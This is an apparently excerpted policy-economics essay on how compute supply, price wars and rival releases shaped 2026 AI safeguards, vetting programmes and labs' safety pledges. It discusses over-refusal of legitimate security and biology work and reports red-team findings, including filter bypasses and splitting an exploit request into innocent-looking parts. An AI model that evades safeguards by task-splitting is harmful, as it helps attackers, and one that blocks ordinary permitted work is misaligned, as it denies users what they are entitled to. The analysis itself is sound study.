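Anthropic's filters interrupted users far less often in November 2026 than in June. Over the same months, the industry added computing capacity, and OpenAI released a model that competed closely with Anthropic's best. This pattern appears consistent with the scarcity claim, but not every safeguard loosened. Anthropic also expanded its vetting of customers, and OpenAI introduced new checks.

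| 2026 | Safeguards | Signs of capacity | Rivals |
|---|---|---|---|
| June | 9 June: Anthropic releases Fable 5 with broad filters. By 11 June: it agrees to make a hidden limit visible | Anthropic plans to charge subscribers extra for Fable 5 until it has more capacity | OpenAI holds back the wide release of GPT-5.6 at the government's request |
| July and August | 1 July: Fable 5 returns with an extra filter. 7 August: biology fallbacks fall by about 85% | Amazon says its planned investment will not meet demand in 2026 | OpenAI delays GPT-6 Astra to strengthen its safeguards |
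| September | 1 September: Fable 5.1 brings about 60% fewer cyber interventions | Typical work costs about 25% less on Fable 5.1 than on Fable 5 | 3 September: OpenAI releases GPT-6 Astra |
| October | 6 October: Anthropic offers three tiers of vetted access for security work | Amazon's cloud has sold nearly all its 2026 capacity | — |
| November and December | 9 November: Fable 5.2 brings about 55% fewer blocks. 20 November: OpenAI's new approval rules take effect. 15 December: Anthropic's stricter login rules are due | Fable 5.2 costs 20% less than Fable 5.1 | Google's Gemini 4 Carbon appears beside Astra in Anthropic's comparison of leading models |

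### Why Fable 5's filters blocked so much

Like Anthropic's redesigned Constitutional Classifiers, Fable 5's filter for hacking requests ran a quick check on every exchange and sent anything suspicious to a separate classifier. Anthropic trained that classifier on examples of harmful exchanges and on attacks generated by its own automated testing systems, according to SC Media's *‘Mythos-level’ Fable model released to public*.

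Many security tasks are "dual use", meaning they help both attackers and defenders. After Fable 5's relaunch in July, Anthropic explained how it sorted these tasks.

| Type of request | Example | What Fable 5 did |
|---|---|---|
| Prohibited | Writing ransomware | Blocked it |
| High-risk dual use | Breaking into a company's network to test its defences | Blocked it until Anthropic had better ways to check who was asking |
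| Low-risk dual use | Scanning publicly accessible systems | Blocked a large fraction |
| Benign | Fixing a known flaw | Allowed it, apart from mistakes |

Anthropic uses the term "safety margin" for the harmless and low-risk requests that it blocks as a precaution. A wide margin makes it harder to disguise a dangerous request as a harmless one, but it also blocks more harmless requests. Anthropic gave Fable 5 a wider margin than its earlier models had.

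Anthropic's safeguards were strictest in biology, where they blocked almost everything at launch. *Improving Fable 5's biology safeguards* (2026) says that the model could outperform experts on some complex tasks and that a filter has trouble telling good purposes from bad ones. For example, scientists making a live vaccine have to grow the pathogen they want to protect against. Anthropic also wanted to launch quickly, and said that waiting for a more precise filter would have delayed the model by weeks or months. Blocking broadly therefore had a commercial benefit too.

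The hacking filter made attacks much harder but not impossible. SC Media reported that in one of Anthropic's tests, an automated attacker succeeded in 5.4% of attempts against Fable 5 and 56.6% against Opus 4.8. The UK AI Security Institute found a way around the filter for single questions within a few hours, though it did not complete a multi-step attack in its short test. Meanwhile, security researchers complained that Fable 5 refused to read a blog post or to "write secure code".

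Anthropic further tightened Fable 5's safeguards when the model returned on 1 July from its government-ordered suspension. *Anthropic's Fable 5 and Mythos 5 Are Back with New Security Guardrails* (Poireault, 2026) reports that in over 99% of cases, a new classifier blocked the technique that had prompted the order.

### The hidden limits became visible, but stayed

After users protested against Fable 5's hidden limits on AI-development work, Anthropic changed the safeguard but did not loosen it. *Anthropic walks back covert capability limits on Claude Fable 5* (Goldman, 2026) quotes two of the critics. Dean Ball, a former White House adviser, wrote that the policy strengthened the argument that laboratories use safety to justify monopolistic behaviour. Jeremy Howard, who heads the research group Fast AI, objected that Anthropic would still use its best model for frontier research while hindering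 everyone else.

Anthropic apologised and made the limits visible, but kept them. In a statement reproduced in *Anthropic Walks Back Policy That Could Have ‘Sabotaged’ AI Researchers Using Claude* (Willison, 2026), it explained that a visible safeguard has to be more robust because people can probe it for weaknesses, whereas a hidden one can be narrower and produce very few false positives. Anthropic warned that users might see more false positives while it refined the visible version.

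Anthropic changed the rule within two days of the launch, too soon for new chips or a new competitor to have made much difference. Public criticism alone was enough to bring about the change, which made Anthropic more open but may also have led it to block more requests.

### Fewer interruptions from August to November

In August Anthropic rewrote the rules its biology classifier learns from, consulted experts and retrained it. In Anthropic's tests, this cut biology fallbacks, in which a weaker model answers instead of Fable 5, by about 85%. Fable 5 could now help people interpret lab results or understand symptoms, but questions about virology, toxicology and molecular design still went to the weaker model. Anthropic had also upgraded that model from Opus 4.8 to Opus 5, so biology users lost less capability in a fallback than before.

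The next large change came on 1 September with Fable 5.1. Kelly's *Claude Fable 5.1* quotes Anthropic's promise that users of Claude Code, its programming tool, would see "an average of around 60% fewer interventions per session" from the cyber safeguards. Axios' *Anthropic releases new models, cost structures and safeguards* (2026) also gives the 60% figure and says it applied to some users.

The September coverage also mentioned an 85% cut in biology interventions, which was probably the August change rather than a new one. The Rundown AI's *Fable 5.1 restarts frontier competition with fewer interruptions and new cost tradeoffs* notes that the cut applied to Fable 5 as well as Fable 5.1.

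Fable 5.2 followed on 9 November. In early testing, it had about 60% fewer cyber blocks and 40% fewer biology blocks than Fable 5.1, according to *Claude Mythos 5.2 arrives with stronger bug hunting and less sandbox-breaking behavior* (Pogorelec, 2026). Anthropic measured all these figures in different sets of products, so they are only roughly comparable. If they were fully comparable, cyber interventions would have fallen to about 16% of their June level and biology interventions to about 9%.

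Fable 5.2 still blocks penetration testing, exploit writing and most biology research. It sends cyber requests to Opus 4.8 and biology requests to Opus 5. Anthropic's *Claude Fable 5.2* lists prices of $8 per million input tokens and $40 per million output tokens, a fifth less than before.

### Did the filters become more precise or more lax?

Anthropic says Fable 5.2's safeguards are as robust as Fable 5.1's. A fall in the number of blocks cannot confirm this, because the filter could be blocking fewer harmless requests or fewer dangerous ones.

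Suppose 100 of 100,000 requests are dangerous. The old filter blocks 5,000 requests, and two possible replacements each block 2,000, or 60% fewer.

| | Dangerous requests blocked | Harmless requests blocked | Dangerous requests missed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Old filter | 99 | 4,901 | 1 |
| More precise filter | 99 | 1,901 | 1 |
| More lax filter | 60 | 1,940 | 40 |

Ordinary users would barely notice a difference between the two new filters, but the lax one misses 40 times as many dangerous requests. Because dangerous requests are rare, the total number of blocks depends almost entirely on how many harmless requests each filter blocks.

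Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) provides better evidence for Fable 5.1. The new filter caught every example in a set of harmful cyber requests, and it resisted an automated attacker about as well as Fable 5's filter had. Gray Swan, a security company, tried to extract information with 100 harmful and 100 dual-use questions. It got useful answers to two of the dual-use questions and none of the harmful ones.

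Trajectory Labs, another outside tester, spent about 74 hours attacking Fable 5.1 and could not get it to produce a complete working exploit by itself. In four sessions, however, the testers split the job into innocent-looking parts and obtained an exploit with help from a weaker model. This is hard for a filter to stop because no single request reveals the goal. Anthropic expected weaker models could have produced similar results without Fable's help.

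These results suggest that Anthropic mostly made the filter more precise. But they come from test questions and hired attackers, so they don't measure how many dangerous requests get through in everyday use.

Fable 5.1 itself was slightly more likely than Fable 5 to help with harmful requests. Anthropic tested both models without filters or product instructions on subjects ranging from drugs to violence. The share of harmless responses fell from 96.94% for Fable 5 to 94.67% for Fable 5.1, so the share of bad responses rose from about 3% to 5%. With the instructions that Anthropic adds on its own website, both models scored about 99.5%. The decline therefore matters more for businesses that use the API without adding safety instructions.

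In July, Anthropic wanted Fable 5 to block searches for software flaws that other widely available models could not find. But Fable 5.1 lets everyone search for flaws in source code, the version of a program that people write and read. It still blocks searches in compiled code, the version that computers run. Anthropic reasons that defenders usually have the source code, while attackers often do not.

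Some of the fall in interventions in September therefore came from a looser rule. A test of forbidden requests would not show this, because it would leave out searches that Anthropic now permits. The looser rule may still improve security, since it helps people repair their own software.

Anthropic's July policy also allowed rivals' progress to loosen its rules automatically. If many widely available models could find a flaw, Anthropic wanted Fable to be able to find and fix it too. It used the same logic to rate jailbreaks, techniques for getting around safeguards. A jailbreak that revealed the Log4Shell flaw in 2021, before anyone knew of it, would have been serious, but it would score zero today because every scanner detects the flaw. A new rival can therefore lead Anthropic to permit more even if no customer threatens to leave.

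The clearest commercial concession was on data retention. Anthropic's *Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5* (2026) states that the company would keep all traffic from these models for 30 days, partly to detect attacks spread over many requests. The Rundown AI reports that by September Anthropic had acknowledged that this made adoption difficult for many businesses, especially in regulated industries. It planned a new system that would keep the data on customers' own infrastructure and send flagged activity to those customers for review.

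Anthropic waived its data retention requirement for eligible customers of Fable 5 and 5.1 before the new system was ready to replace it, and it continued the exemption for Fable 5.2. The added risk may be small if these customers are well-known companies. But Anthropic gave up a safeguard that it had said was discouraging customers.

### Anthropic expanded its vetting

As Anthropic's filters became less intrusive, the company expanded its system for vetting people who wanted fewer restrictions. In August it widened defenders' access to Mythos 5 and offered $35 million in usage credits to open-source developers, according to ThaiCERT's *Anthropic Expands Access to Mythos 5 AI Model to Strengthen Cyber Defense* (2026). In October it replaced its single level of access for security work with three levels, described in Anthropic's *Cyber Verification Program* (2026).

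| Tier | Work it allows | Who can apply | Maximum users | Target for a decision |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Defense | Investigating attacks, analysing malware, confirming flaws | Organisations and individuals | No default limit | Two days |
| Red Team | Authorised break-in tests and exploit development | Organisations | 75 | Two weeks |
| Specialized | The same kinds of test on critical systems such as power grids | Organisations | 25 | None |

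Individual applicants need a government-issued photo ID and may have to take a live selfie. Organisations applying for Red Team access must confirm that they run background checks and provide evidence of their work, such as professional certifications or a redacted test report. Anthropic reviews applications for the Specialized tier together with the US government. From 15 December, even the Defense tier requires phishing-resistant logins.

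An earlier version of Anthropic's *Cyber Verification Program* (2026) gives reasons for rejecting applicants. Organisations may be ineligible if their main business is not defensive. Anthropic also considers whether someone could force them to hand over access, and it is more cautious about organisations that mainly serve military, intelligence or law enforcement customers. Some of these applicants could be large customers, so the rules may cost Anthropic revenue, but it has not said how much.

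The programme resembles the production review that OpenAI abolished in 2022. A security firm that wants to use its access for clients needs separate approval for each service. Anthropic is wary of open-ended products, as OpenAI's reviewers were in 2020, and does not yet accept applications for products that let the firm's clients give the model their own instructions.

However, OpenAI's review delayed customers who wanted to launch ordinary products, while Anthropic's ordinary customers can skip its vetting. Those who pass the vetting can buy something that the filters would otherwise block. Vetting therefore lets Anthropic make additional sales, which gives it a reason to keep vetting even when it has plenty of chips.

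By autumn Anthropic was also short of reviewers. It warned that decisions on Red Team access were taking more than two weeks because of high demand. More data centres would not speed up these decisions, and might slow them if cheaper computing attracted more applicants.

### OpenAI added checks

OpenAI's rules became stricter in several ways. Since 2025 it has required organisations to verify their identity before they can use some of its advanced models through the API. This check is much lighter than its 2020 review because it confirms who a customer is without assessing what they plan to build.

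GPT-6 Astra, released in September 2026, came with more intrusive safeguards. It was the first model OpenAI rated "Critical" for cyber capability under its own safety framework. The Rundown AI reports that OpenAI paused some frontier training for two weeks and delayed Astra's release to strengthen its safeguards. Kelly, whose company sells monitoring software for AI agents, quotes OpenAI's warning that the safeguards could slow, pause or stop legitimate work, including work with no obvious connection to cybersecurity. When the safeguards pause a task on the API, the task stops.

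Not all of this was safety gatekeeping, since Astra's monitoring also covers unauthorised actions by the model, which can occur even when the customer is harmless. There was a separate version for security work, GPT-6 Cyber, which appears in Anthropic's November comparison.

OpenAI's *November 2026 Usage Policies update* (2026) introduced approval requirements for intermediaries, the companies that pass on access to its models. Without such a rule, a customer that OpenAI had rejected could buy access from a reseller. The rule may also help OpenAI commercially by giving it more control over who can train a competing model on its outputs. The same update clarified OpenAI's ban on such training.

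OpenAI also requires approval for national security and law enforcement uses. But it described this as incorporating existing principles, and its October 2025 policies already required approval for national security and intelligence uses. The November change therefore only partly tightened its policies.

### Did the shortage end?

The research group Epoch AI (2026), in *Agentic inference capacity grew 4.6× in a year*, estimated that the world's capacity to run AI agents grew 4.6-fold in the year to mid-2026, or about 46% a quarter. Anthropic's revenue more than tripled in the first quarter of 2026. Revenue is an imperfect measure of computing needs, and Anthropic could obtain a growing share of the world's chips, but the comparison shows how capacity could grow quickly and still be scarce.

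Anthropic's sales rules suggest that the shortage eased but did not end. The company had promised to return Fable to its subscription plans when capacity allowed. In October, subscribers on Pro, its cheaper individual plan, still had to pay extra for Fable 5.1, while those on the more expensive Max plan could use it for up to half of their weekly allowance. Anthropic may also have kept these limits to increase its profits, but Amazon's cloud was still nearly sold out for the year.

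It is hard to find a provider with spare capacity to compare with Anthropic. OpenAI, which said in spring that it had added computing capacity faster than Anthropic, kept its vetting and added rules for resellers in November. But it may still have had no spare chips.

Elon Musk's xAI and Google could rent out their chips, and Anthropic bought computing from both Musk and Google. Those purchases make xAI and Google look like better candidates. But because their chips had buyers, their behaviour cannot show what a provider does with chips that nobody wants, whatever vetting they do.

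Extra chips would also have been a weak reason to loosen Fable's filters, because the filters saved little computing. When the testing company Artificial Analysis evaluated Fable 5.1, fallbacks to Opus models produced roughly 4% of the output tokens, according to The Rundown AI. In June Opus cost half as much as Fable. If it also used half as much computing per token, the fallbacks saved only about 2% of the computing. Anthropic probably wouldn't annoy its customers for such a small saving, or need new data centres before it could give the saving up.

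### Competition changed more than capacity did

Anthropic's lead narrowed in the autumn, which makes 2026 a better test of growing competition than of abundant computing. In Anthropic's November comparison, GPT-6 Astra outscored Fable 5.1 on seven of the ten tests with scores for both. Artificial Analysis had ranked Fable 5.1 first overall in early September, with Astra second. By either measure, many customers had a credible alternative to Fable 5.1.

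Joseph Perla, who founded a company that routes requests between AI models, told Axios that his users wanted to rely less on Claude, partly because of its interventions. In *Introducing Claude Fable 5.1 and Claude Mythos 5.1* (2026), Anthropic presented the release as a response to customer feedback on price, data retention and safeguards.

The timing is less helpful for judging whether Astra prompted these changes. Anthropic had promised to reduce false positives when it launched Fable 5 in June, and it made the large biology change four weeks before Astra came out. Fable 5.1 came out two days before Astra, so it was not a response to the release itself, though it could have been a response to the expectation of it. Only the November reductions clearly followed Astra, and by then Anthropic had also had five months to improve its filters.

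OpenAI's behaviour is harder to explain by competition alone. It was trying to catch up with Anthropic, so it had a strong reason to launch Astra with fewer interruptions than Fable, but it released the model with safeguards that it expected to cause more friction than it ultimately wanted. Anthropic had done the same with Fable 5, so both companies may begin with broad filters when a model is new and dangerous, then narrow them as they learn which requests are harmless. Competition could still determine how fast they narrow the filters and whether they stop before dangerous requests get through.

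## What does price competition do to voluntary safeguards?

Anthropic and OpenAI fought a price war in the second half of 2026 while deciding how heavily to filter their new models. Lower prices leave less money for safeguards only if margins shrink, so the effect depends on how much of the price drop came from lower costs.

### How far have prices fallen?

Epoch AI's *How persistent is the inference cost burden?* (2026) estimates that the cost of a fixed level of AI ability falls very roughly five- to tenfold a year. In April 2025, for example, a model needed about 43 million tokens to score 27% on FrontierMath, a test of hard mathematics. By December, a newer model needed 5 million, at about a third of the cost. In an older Epoch AI series, with data to March 2025, the cost fell between 9-fold and 900-fold a year, depending on the task. These figures come from benchmarks, which tend to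 overstate the ability of small models trained to imitate larger ones, so the cost may fall more slowly in everyday use.

Better chips explain only part of the fall in the cost of AI abilities. A dollar spent on AI chips buys about 49% more performance each year, according to Epoch AI's *Trends in AI* (2026). If the cost of an ability falls fivefold in a year, a factor of about 3.4 has to come from elsewhere, such as smaller models, better software or thinner profit margins.

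The newest models can still cost more than their predecessors. The table gives list prices per million input and output tokens, mostly from *OpenAI and Anthropic cut their LLM prices by up to 80%* (Woolf, 2026).

| Model line | Summer 2026 | Autumn 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Anthropic's Fable | Fable 5: $10 / $50 | Fable 5.2: $8 / $40 |
| Anthropic's Opus | Opus 5: $5 / $25 | Opus 5.5: $4 / $20 |
| OpenAI's Astra | — | GPT-6 Astra: $10 / $50 |
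| OpenAI's Sol | GPT-5.6 Sol: $5 / $30 | GPT-6.1 Sol: $2 / $10 |
| OpenAI's Luna | GPT-5.6 Luna: $1 / $6 | GPT-6 Luna: $0.10 / $0.50 |

High prices for the top models did not protect either company for long. Opus 5.5 came out three weeks after Fable 5.1 and cost 60% less, and Woolf considers it the better model. GPT-6.1 Sol came out less than four weeks after Astra, and Woolf found it about as good at a fifth of the price.

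List prices also show only part of the competition. A coding agent repeatedly rereads its earlier conversation, for which providers charge a lower "cached" rate. With Fable 5.1, that rate fell from $1 to 25 cents per million tokens. Woolf estimates that this made coding work 70–75% cheaper. An agent that writes a lot would save much less, because Fable's output cost 200 times as much per token as cached text.

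Both companies said they were passing on savings from greater efficiency. That is plausible, and it helps explain how prices fell while computing was scarce, since a provider can serve more customers with the same chips if its model needs less computing. But competition clearly mattered too. On OpenAI's own chart of quality against cost, GPT-5.6 Luna would have lost to a Chinese open-weight model, DeepSeek V4 Pro, without its 80% price cut in July. Ara Kharazian, an economist at the corporate-spending company Ramp, said in *What AI slowdown?* (Nolan, 2026) that the price war was reducing both companies' ability to profit from their models.

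### Who still has pricing power?

*The Emerging Market for Intelligence* (Demirer, Fradkin and colleagues, 2025) studied purchases through Microsoft Azure and OpenRouter, a marketplace that passes requests to hundreds of models. It found that the price of GPT-4-level ability had fallen about a thousandfold in two years.

Until the end of 2025, price competition was strongest among companies that run open-weight models. Any company with enough chips can sell access to the same model, and 14 of these models had at least ten sellers. Weighted by use, prices for open-weight models changed in 10.5% of weeks, versus 0.9% for closed models. Developers of closed models usually kept the launch price until they replaced the model, and they could charge about ten times as much as sellers of open-weight models with similar benchmark scores. Even so, open-weight models' share of OpenRouter's traffic fell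 from 45% in August 2025 to 25% in December.

Customers rarely switched developers when a new model appeared. When Anthropic released Claude 3.7 Sonnet, its users came almost entirely from Claude 3.5 Sonnet, and OpenAI's and Google's models lost little. More than half of the firms on Azure used only one model in a given month, and most of the rest did over 90% of their work with one. But Anthropic, Google and xAI each led OpenRouter's rankings at some point in 2025, so a developer can lose its lead in much less than a year.

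A market can be competitive overall and still leave a provider with power over particular customers. Du (*Tiered Super-Moore's Law*, 2026) reports that a standard index of market concentration fell from 4,558 to 2,086 in three years. The index adds up the squares of the sellers' percentage shares, so the fall is like going from about two equal sellers to about five. For programming alone, Demirer and colleagues found values between 3,000 and 5,000, which is like having two or three equal sellers.

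More recent data suggest that Anthropic has more pricing power than OpenAI but is losing it. *The latest 'crack in the thesis' for the trillion-dollar AI boom* (Roytburg, 2026) reports Ramp's figures for what American businesses pay per million tokens after discounts and changes of model. The average fell from $1.15 in March 2026 to 68 cents in September, when Anthropic's customers were paying 90 cents and OpenAI's were paying 48 cents. Kharazian thought Anthropic "probably has some pricing power", though OpenAI was winning business from it by charging less. Only 3.6% of the businesses used open-weight or Chinese models.

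*How should AI be priced?*, from the Toulouse School of Economics, predicts a similar split. When cheap open-weight models arrive, the least demanding customers switch to them and the most demanding stay with premium models, so the closed provider mainly has to cut prices for those in between. In autumn 2026, Sol and Luna became much cheaper while Astra and Fable stayed at or near $10. The profits that could pay for safeguards will therefore probably come from the newest closed models, and a provider may have only months to earn them.

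### The cheaper models kept their filters

On the day OpenAI undercut it with GPT-6 Sol, Anthropic lowered the price of its Opus models and filtered them more heavily. Nolan reports that the lower-priced Opus 5.5 came with the level of hacking, biology and AI-development safeguards that Anthropic had previously reserved for Fable 5.1.

This is good evidence that a price war doesn't immediately lead providers to remove their models' safeguards. But the test was fairly easy, because modern filters take little compute and Anthropic could still charge twice what OpenAI charged for GPT-6 Sol.

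Vetting is harder to sustain for a cheap model, as it was when GPT-3 became cheaper. If a review again costs $50, a Fable 5.2 customer has to buy 1.25 million output tokens to cover it, while a GPT-6 Luna customer has to buy 100 million. A provider can therefore afford to vet people who want its newest model long after vetting has become uneconomic for its cheapest one. The danger is that cheap models will gain the abilities of today's expensive ones. If next year's Luna can do what Fable does now, Anthropic and OpenAI will have far less revenue per user to pay for their present method of vetting the most dangerous uses.

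Some providers have little or no room to cut prices. Fast Company Middle East reports that the Chinese developer Zhipu earned a gross margin of 3% on its API in 2024 and 19% in 2025, before it raised its prices. Alibaba offered its Qwen 3.6 model free through OpenRouter, and users consumed nearly 1.5 trillion tokens in one day. Because such providers can't offer a lower price to make up for an annoying filter, this part of the market comes closest to the conditions under which Dewatripont and Tirole expect competition to erode safeguards.

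### Promises that depend on rivals

Rivals can also weaken safeguards without changing their prices, because the leading developers' own safety policies allow for what competitors do.

| Policy | Condition | What follows |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI's Preparedness Framework, April 2025 | A rival releases a highly dangerous system without comparable safeguards | OpenAI may lower its own requirements |
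| Google DeepMind's Frontier Safety Framework, February 2025 | Other developers do not adopt similar protocols | Google DeepMind may not adopt some of its own |
| Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy, February 2026 | Anthropic has a significant lead and sees a serious risk of catastrophe | Anthropic promises to delay |

OpenAI's clause lets it lower its safeguards in response to a careless rival only if it confirms that the rival's release has changed the risk, concludes that lowering them would not add meaningfully to that risk, and announces the change. Its safeguards must also remain stronger than the rival's. Google DeepMind reasons that some precautions do society little good unless the whole industry takes them.

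Anthropic's policy ties restraint to being in the lead. GovAI's *Anthropic’s RSP v3.0* explains that in the original version, the company promised to pause development and deployment if it could not put adequate protections in place before its models became more dangerous. Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) dropped that promise and added an appendix called "Commitments Related to Competitors". Anthropic now promises to delay only while it is ahead. This resembles the race model of Armstrong and colleagues, in which the size of a team's lead limits how much safety it can choose and still win.

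None of these clauses depends on prices or spare chips, so they aren't evidence about the effect of scarce capacity. They do support the weak claim that a capability lead makes restraint more likely. They also cover different kinds of restraint. OpenAI's clause applies directly to the safeguards on a model it sells, whereas Anthropic's old promise mainly concerned building the next model. A company could refuse to pause its research and still filter every customer's requests.

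Anthropic's main argument for narrowing its safety pledge was that stopping on its own could make the world less safe. It warned that "the developers with the weakest protections would set the pace" (quoted in Shapero, 2026, *Anthropic narrows AI safety policy pledge*). One executive, quoted by Semafor, said it made no sense to make unilateral commitments "if competitors are blazing ahead". The company also blamed "heightened competition" and a lack of effective regulation in a statement reported by Firstpost.

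The argument for continuing depends on what would happen if Anthropic stopped. If equally capable but less careful rivals would take its customers and staff, stopping might achieve little. If Anthropic's releases push those rivals to hurry, continuing adds to the danger Anthropic describes. Every developer can also cite the others as its reason for continuing, and if they all do, nobody learns whether the others would have stopped.

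Critics made a related charge in November 2026, in a statement organised by the Center for AI Safety, a non-profit research group. They called Anthropic "not a safe AI company" and accused it of warning about self-improving AI while racing to build it first. The organisers also cited the abandoned promise to pause. More than 1,000 people signed within a week. The signatories ranged from safety researchers to people who want AI to advance faster, so they probably did not all object to the same thing.

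Axios' *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown* (2026) compares the labs' situation to the prisoner's dilemma, in which each player does better by defecting, whatever the other does. But the Daily Caller News Foundation quotes Anthropic as saying in June that it expected to slow down or pause if other leading developers verifiably did the same. A company with those preferences is not in a prisoner's dilemma, because it would rather stop when the others stop, and it mainly needs proof that they have.

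But in the same announcement, as quoted by Quartz, Anthropic said that "the incentive to defect quietly is enormous", since whoever continued could take the lead. If that incentive is strong enough, proof will not be enough and the companies will also need some penalty for cheating. Amodei and Altman both publicly called for a coordinated slowdown in September. Later that month, their companies released competing models on the same day, though neither was a major step up in ability.

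### A refusal that cost hundreds of millions of dollars

Companies seldom disclose what a safety rule costs them, but Anthropic gave an estimate for one. In September 2025 it barred companies more than half owned, directly or indirectly, by firms based in countries where it does not sell Claude, such as China. It had already refused customers inside China, but Chinese firms could still buy access through subsidiaries elsewhere. An Anthropic executive told the Financial Times that the new rule would cost it sales in the low hundreds of millions of dollars.

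Anthropic's revenue was then running at about $5 billion a year, so a loss of $200 million would have been about 4% of sales. The loss of profit would have been smaller, at $100 million if serving those customers cost half of what they paid, and less if other customers bought the freed capacity.

No law required the exclusion, so it shows that a provider will sometimes give up substantial revenue, in this case 4% of sales, for a restriction it adopts voluntarily. But it does not refute the strong claim, because Anthropic had pricing power among programmers and was already imposing weekly limits on heavy users of its coding tool, a sign that capacity was tight.

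Anthropic's motive was also mixed, combining concern about harm to others with one at least partly about competition. It said that Chinese law could force these companies to share data or cooperate with the intelligence services, and that their work might end up helping China's military. It also said the companies could use distillation to improve their own models and compete with American companies.

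### Do customers pay for safety?

If customers valued safeguards enough, price competition would encourage providers to improve them. Businesses do seem to pay for something that benchmarks don't measure, since most choose closed models over open-weight ones that score as well and cost a tenth as much. Demirer and colleagues suggest that the benchmarks may not capture real differences in ability, or that buyers may worry about an open-weight model's reputation, privacy or customer support.

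However, reliability and privacy protect the buyer, while safety gatekeeping protects other people. A bank has good reason to pay for a model that won't leak its data or give its customers false advice. It gains much less from a filter that stops a stranger using the same model to attack a hospital, and that filter can also block legitimate work by the bank's own security team. So Anthropic's higher prices don't show that customers value its refusals, because they may just prefer its models for programming.

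Some customers see the restrictions as a reason to leave. *Fable in Shackles*, an essay for investors from June 2026, argues that security and biology companies with only a filtered API are at a disadvantage to competitors with trusted access. It predicts that some will run open-weight models themselves. Trusted access can keep such customers, but only if the provider approves them.

Safeguards have nonetheless spread from one developer to another. Anthropic published its first Responsible Scaling Policy in September 2023. OpenAI followed with its Preparedness Framework that December, and Google DeepMind published a framework in May 2024. The *International AI Safety Report* (Bengio, Clare et al., 2026) counts 12 companies that published or updated such frameworks in 2025. Several also added safeguards to new models that year because tests could not rule out that the models would help novices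 make biological weapons.

Imitation probably helped published safety policies spread. Once one developer has a policy, customers, employees and governments can ask the others why they have none. But the developers' models also became dangerous at about the same time, which would have given each developer its own reason to act, and a few governments had begun to turn some of these practices into law. Publishing a policy also costs a company less than turning away customers, so the spread of these policies shows that competition can raise the minimum a company has to promise, but is weaker evidence of how much revenue it will refuse.

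### Can gatekeeping create market power?

Market power may make gatekeeping possible, but gatekeeping may also help a provider keep its market power. If restrictions keep rivals from copying a model, the provider can charge high prices for longer. An outsider who sees market power and strict safeguards together may then wrongly conclude that the market power led to the safeguards.

Ben Thompson makes much of this case in his June Stratechery essay. He observes that leading developers lose billions building models that are then "distilled and commoditized" by open-weight competitors, mostly Chinese. To escape this, he argues, they have to deal directly with users and replace the software companies in between. He expects Anthropic to restrict its API, increasingly offer its models' abilities through its own specialised products, and justify this as a safety measure. He does not say that the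 safety filters themselves prevent copying. *Fable in Shackles* comes closer to that claim, arguing that limiting the best models to vetted customers would make distillation harder and turn access into a competitive advantage.

The GPU-hour example shows why this could pay. A provider sells 100 hours a day at a margin of $8 an hour, which falls to 50 cents once imitators catch up. Epoch AI estimates that open-weight models have trailed closed ones by about four months on average since January 2026. Suppose a restriction turns away 5% of sales but lengthens that lead from four months to six. Over the six months, the provider would lose about $7,200 in refused sales but earn about $45,000 more from the two extra months at the higher margin, so it would adopt the restriction even if it cared nothing about safety.

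This explanation works only for restrictions that hinder competitors, which can include distillation filters, bans on Chinese-owned companies, limits on frontier AI development and withholding a model. A filter that blocks requests for ransomware does little to extend a provider's lead, and it annoys legitimate customers. Market power gained from gatekeeping therefore cannot explain why Anthropic put its hacking and biology filters on Opus 5.5.

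Anthropic gives a safety reason even for the restrictions that help it commercially. In the system card for Fable 5, quoted by Stratechery, the company says it fears speeding up less careful developers, though it admits it is unsure how severe this risk is. It also notes that its terms already forbade customers to use Claude to develop competing models, and presents the technical limits as a way to stop those most willing to break the rule. But even a sincere company may notice the safety benefits of a profitable rule more readily than those of an expensive one.

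The advantage is also limited, because restrictions on copying can slow an imitator but do little against a competitor with the money and skill to build its own model. OpenAI matched Fable within three months of its launch, and the prices Anthropic's customers actually paid fell by 22% between the start of August and early September, despite the company's restrictions.

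## What does a refusal achieve when the customer can go elsewhere?

A provider can give up real money to turn away a dangerous customer and still prevent no harm, because the customer may get the same help from a rival the next day. How much good a refusal does depends on the alternatives:

> harm prevented = expected harm × chance that the customer finds no adequate substitute

Suppose a criminal wants help with an attack that has a 1% chance of causing $10 million of damage, so the expected harm is $100,000. A provider with no rivals prevents all of it by refusing. If two rivals sell equally good models, and each independently recognises and refuses 80% of criminals, there is a 64% chance (0.8 × 0.8) that both also refuse this one.

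| Alternatives open to the refused criminal | Chance of finding no substitute | Harm prevented |
|---|---|---|
| None | 100% | $100,000 |
| Two rivals that each refuse 80% of criminals | 64% | $64,000 |
| Nine such rivals | 13% | $13,000 |
| Two rivals, one of which serves everyone | 0% | $0 |
| An equally able open-weight model | 0% | $0 |

A criminal who applies to three careful providers gets past at least one 49% of the time, compared with 20% with only one provider. If the three pooled their information and refused the same people, the figure would return to 20%.

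A refusal still has some value when the customer's alternative is weaker. If the attack would succeed 60% as often with an inferior open-weight model, refusing prevents $40,000 of the $100,000 in expected harm.

Harmless customers can go elsewhere too, which makes false positives less damaging. Axios' *A Chinese lab's new model is nearly as good at hacking* (2026) reports that guardrails on leading American models blocked requests from Hugging Face, a company that hosts open models, while it was investigating a breach. Hugging Face instead used GLM-5.2, an open-weight model from Zhipu, which calls itself Z.ai outside China.

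### Kraakman's conditions for gatekeepers

Lawyers and accountants can also stop wrongdoing by refusing to take part in it. Kraakman (1986), in *Gatekeepers*, asked when the law should make such people liable for misconduct they could have prevented. He set four conditions:

- The misconduct is serious, and penalties on the wrongdoers themselves cannot deter it.
- Gatekeepers have too little private incentive to prevent it.
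- They can and will prevent it reliably, whatever the wrongdoers want and whatever alternatives the market offers them.
- Legal rules can get them to detect it at a reasonable cost.

Hacking from abroad fits Kraakman's first condition well, since the police often cannot reach the hacker. AI providers have the most trouble meeting the third. A company that needs an audit before it can sell shares must find an auditor willing to sign, and every auditor faces similar legal duties, but a hacker needs only one capable model with weak safeguards. Kraakman was also writing about legal duties, which can bind even the least careful gatekeeper in a market, whereas a voluntary refusal binds only the company that makes it.

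Kraakman distinguished "bouncers", who keep wrongdoers out, from "chaperones", who watch for misconduct during an ongoing relationship. An AI provider acts as a bouncer when it vets customers and as a chaperone when it monitors API use. Both methods fail if the wrongdoer can use an unsupervised alternative instead.

### "If we refuse, someone else will"

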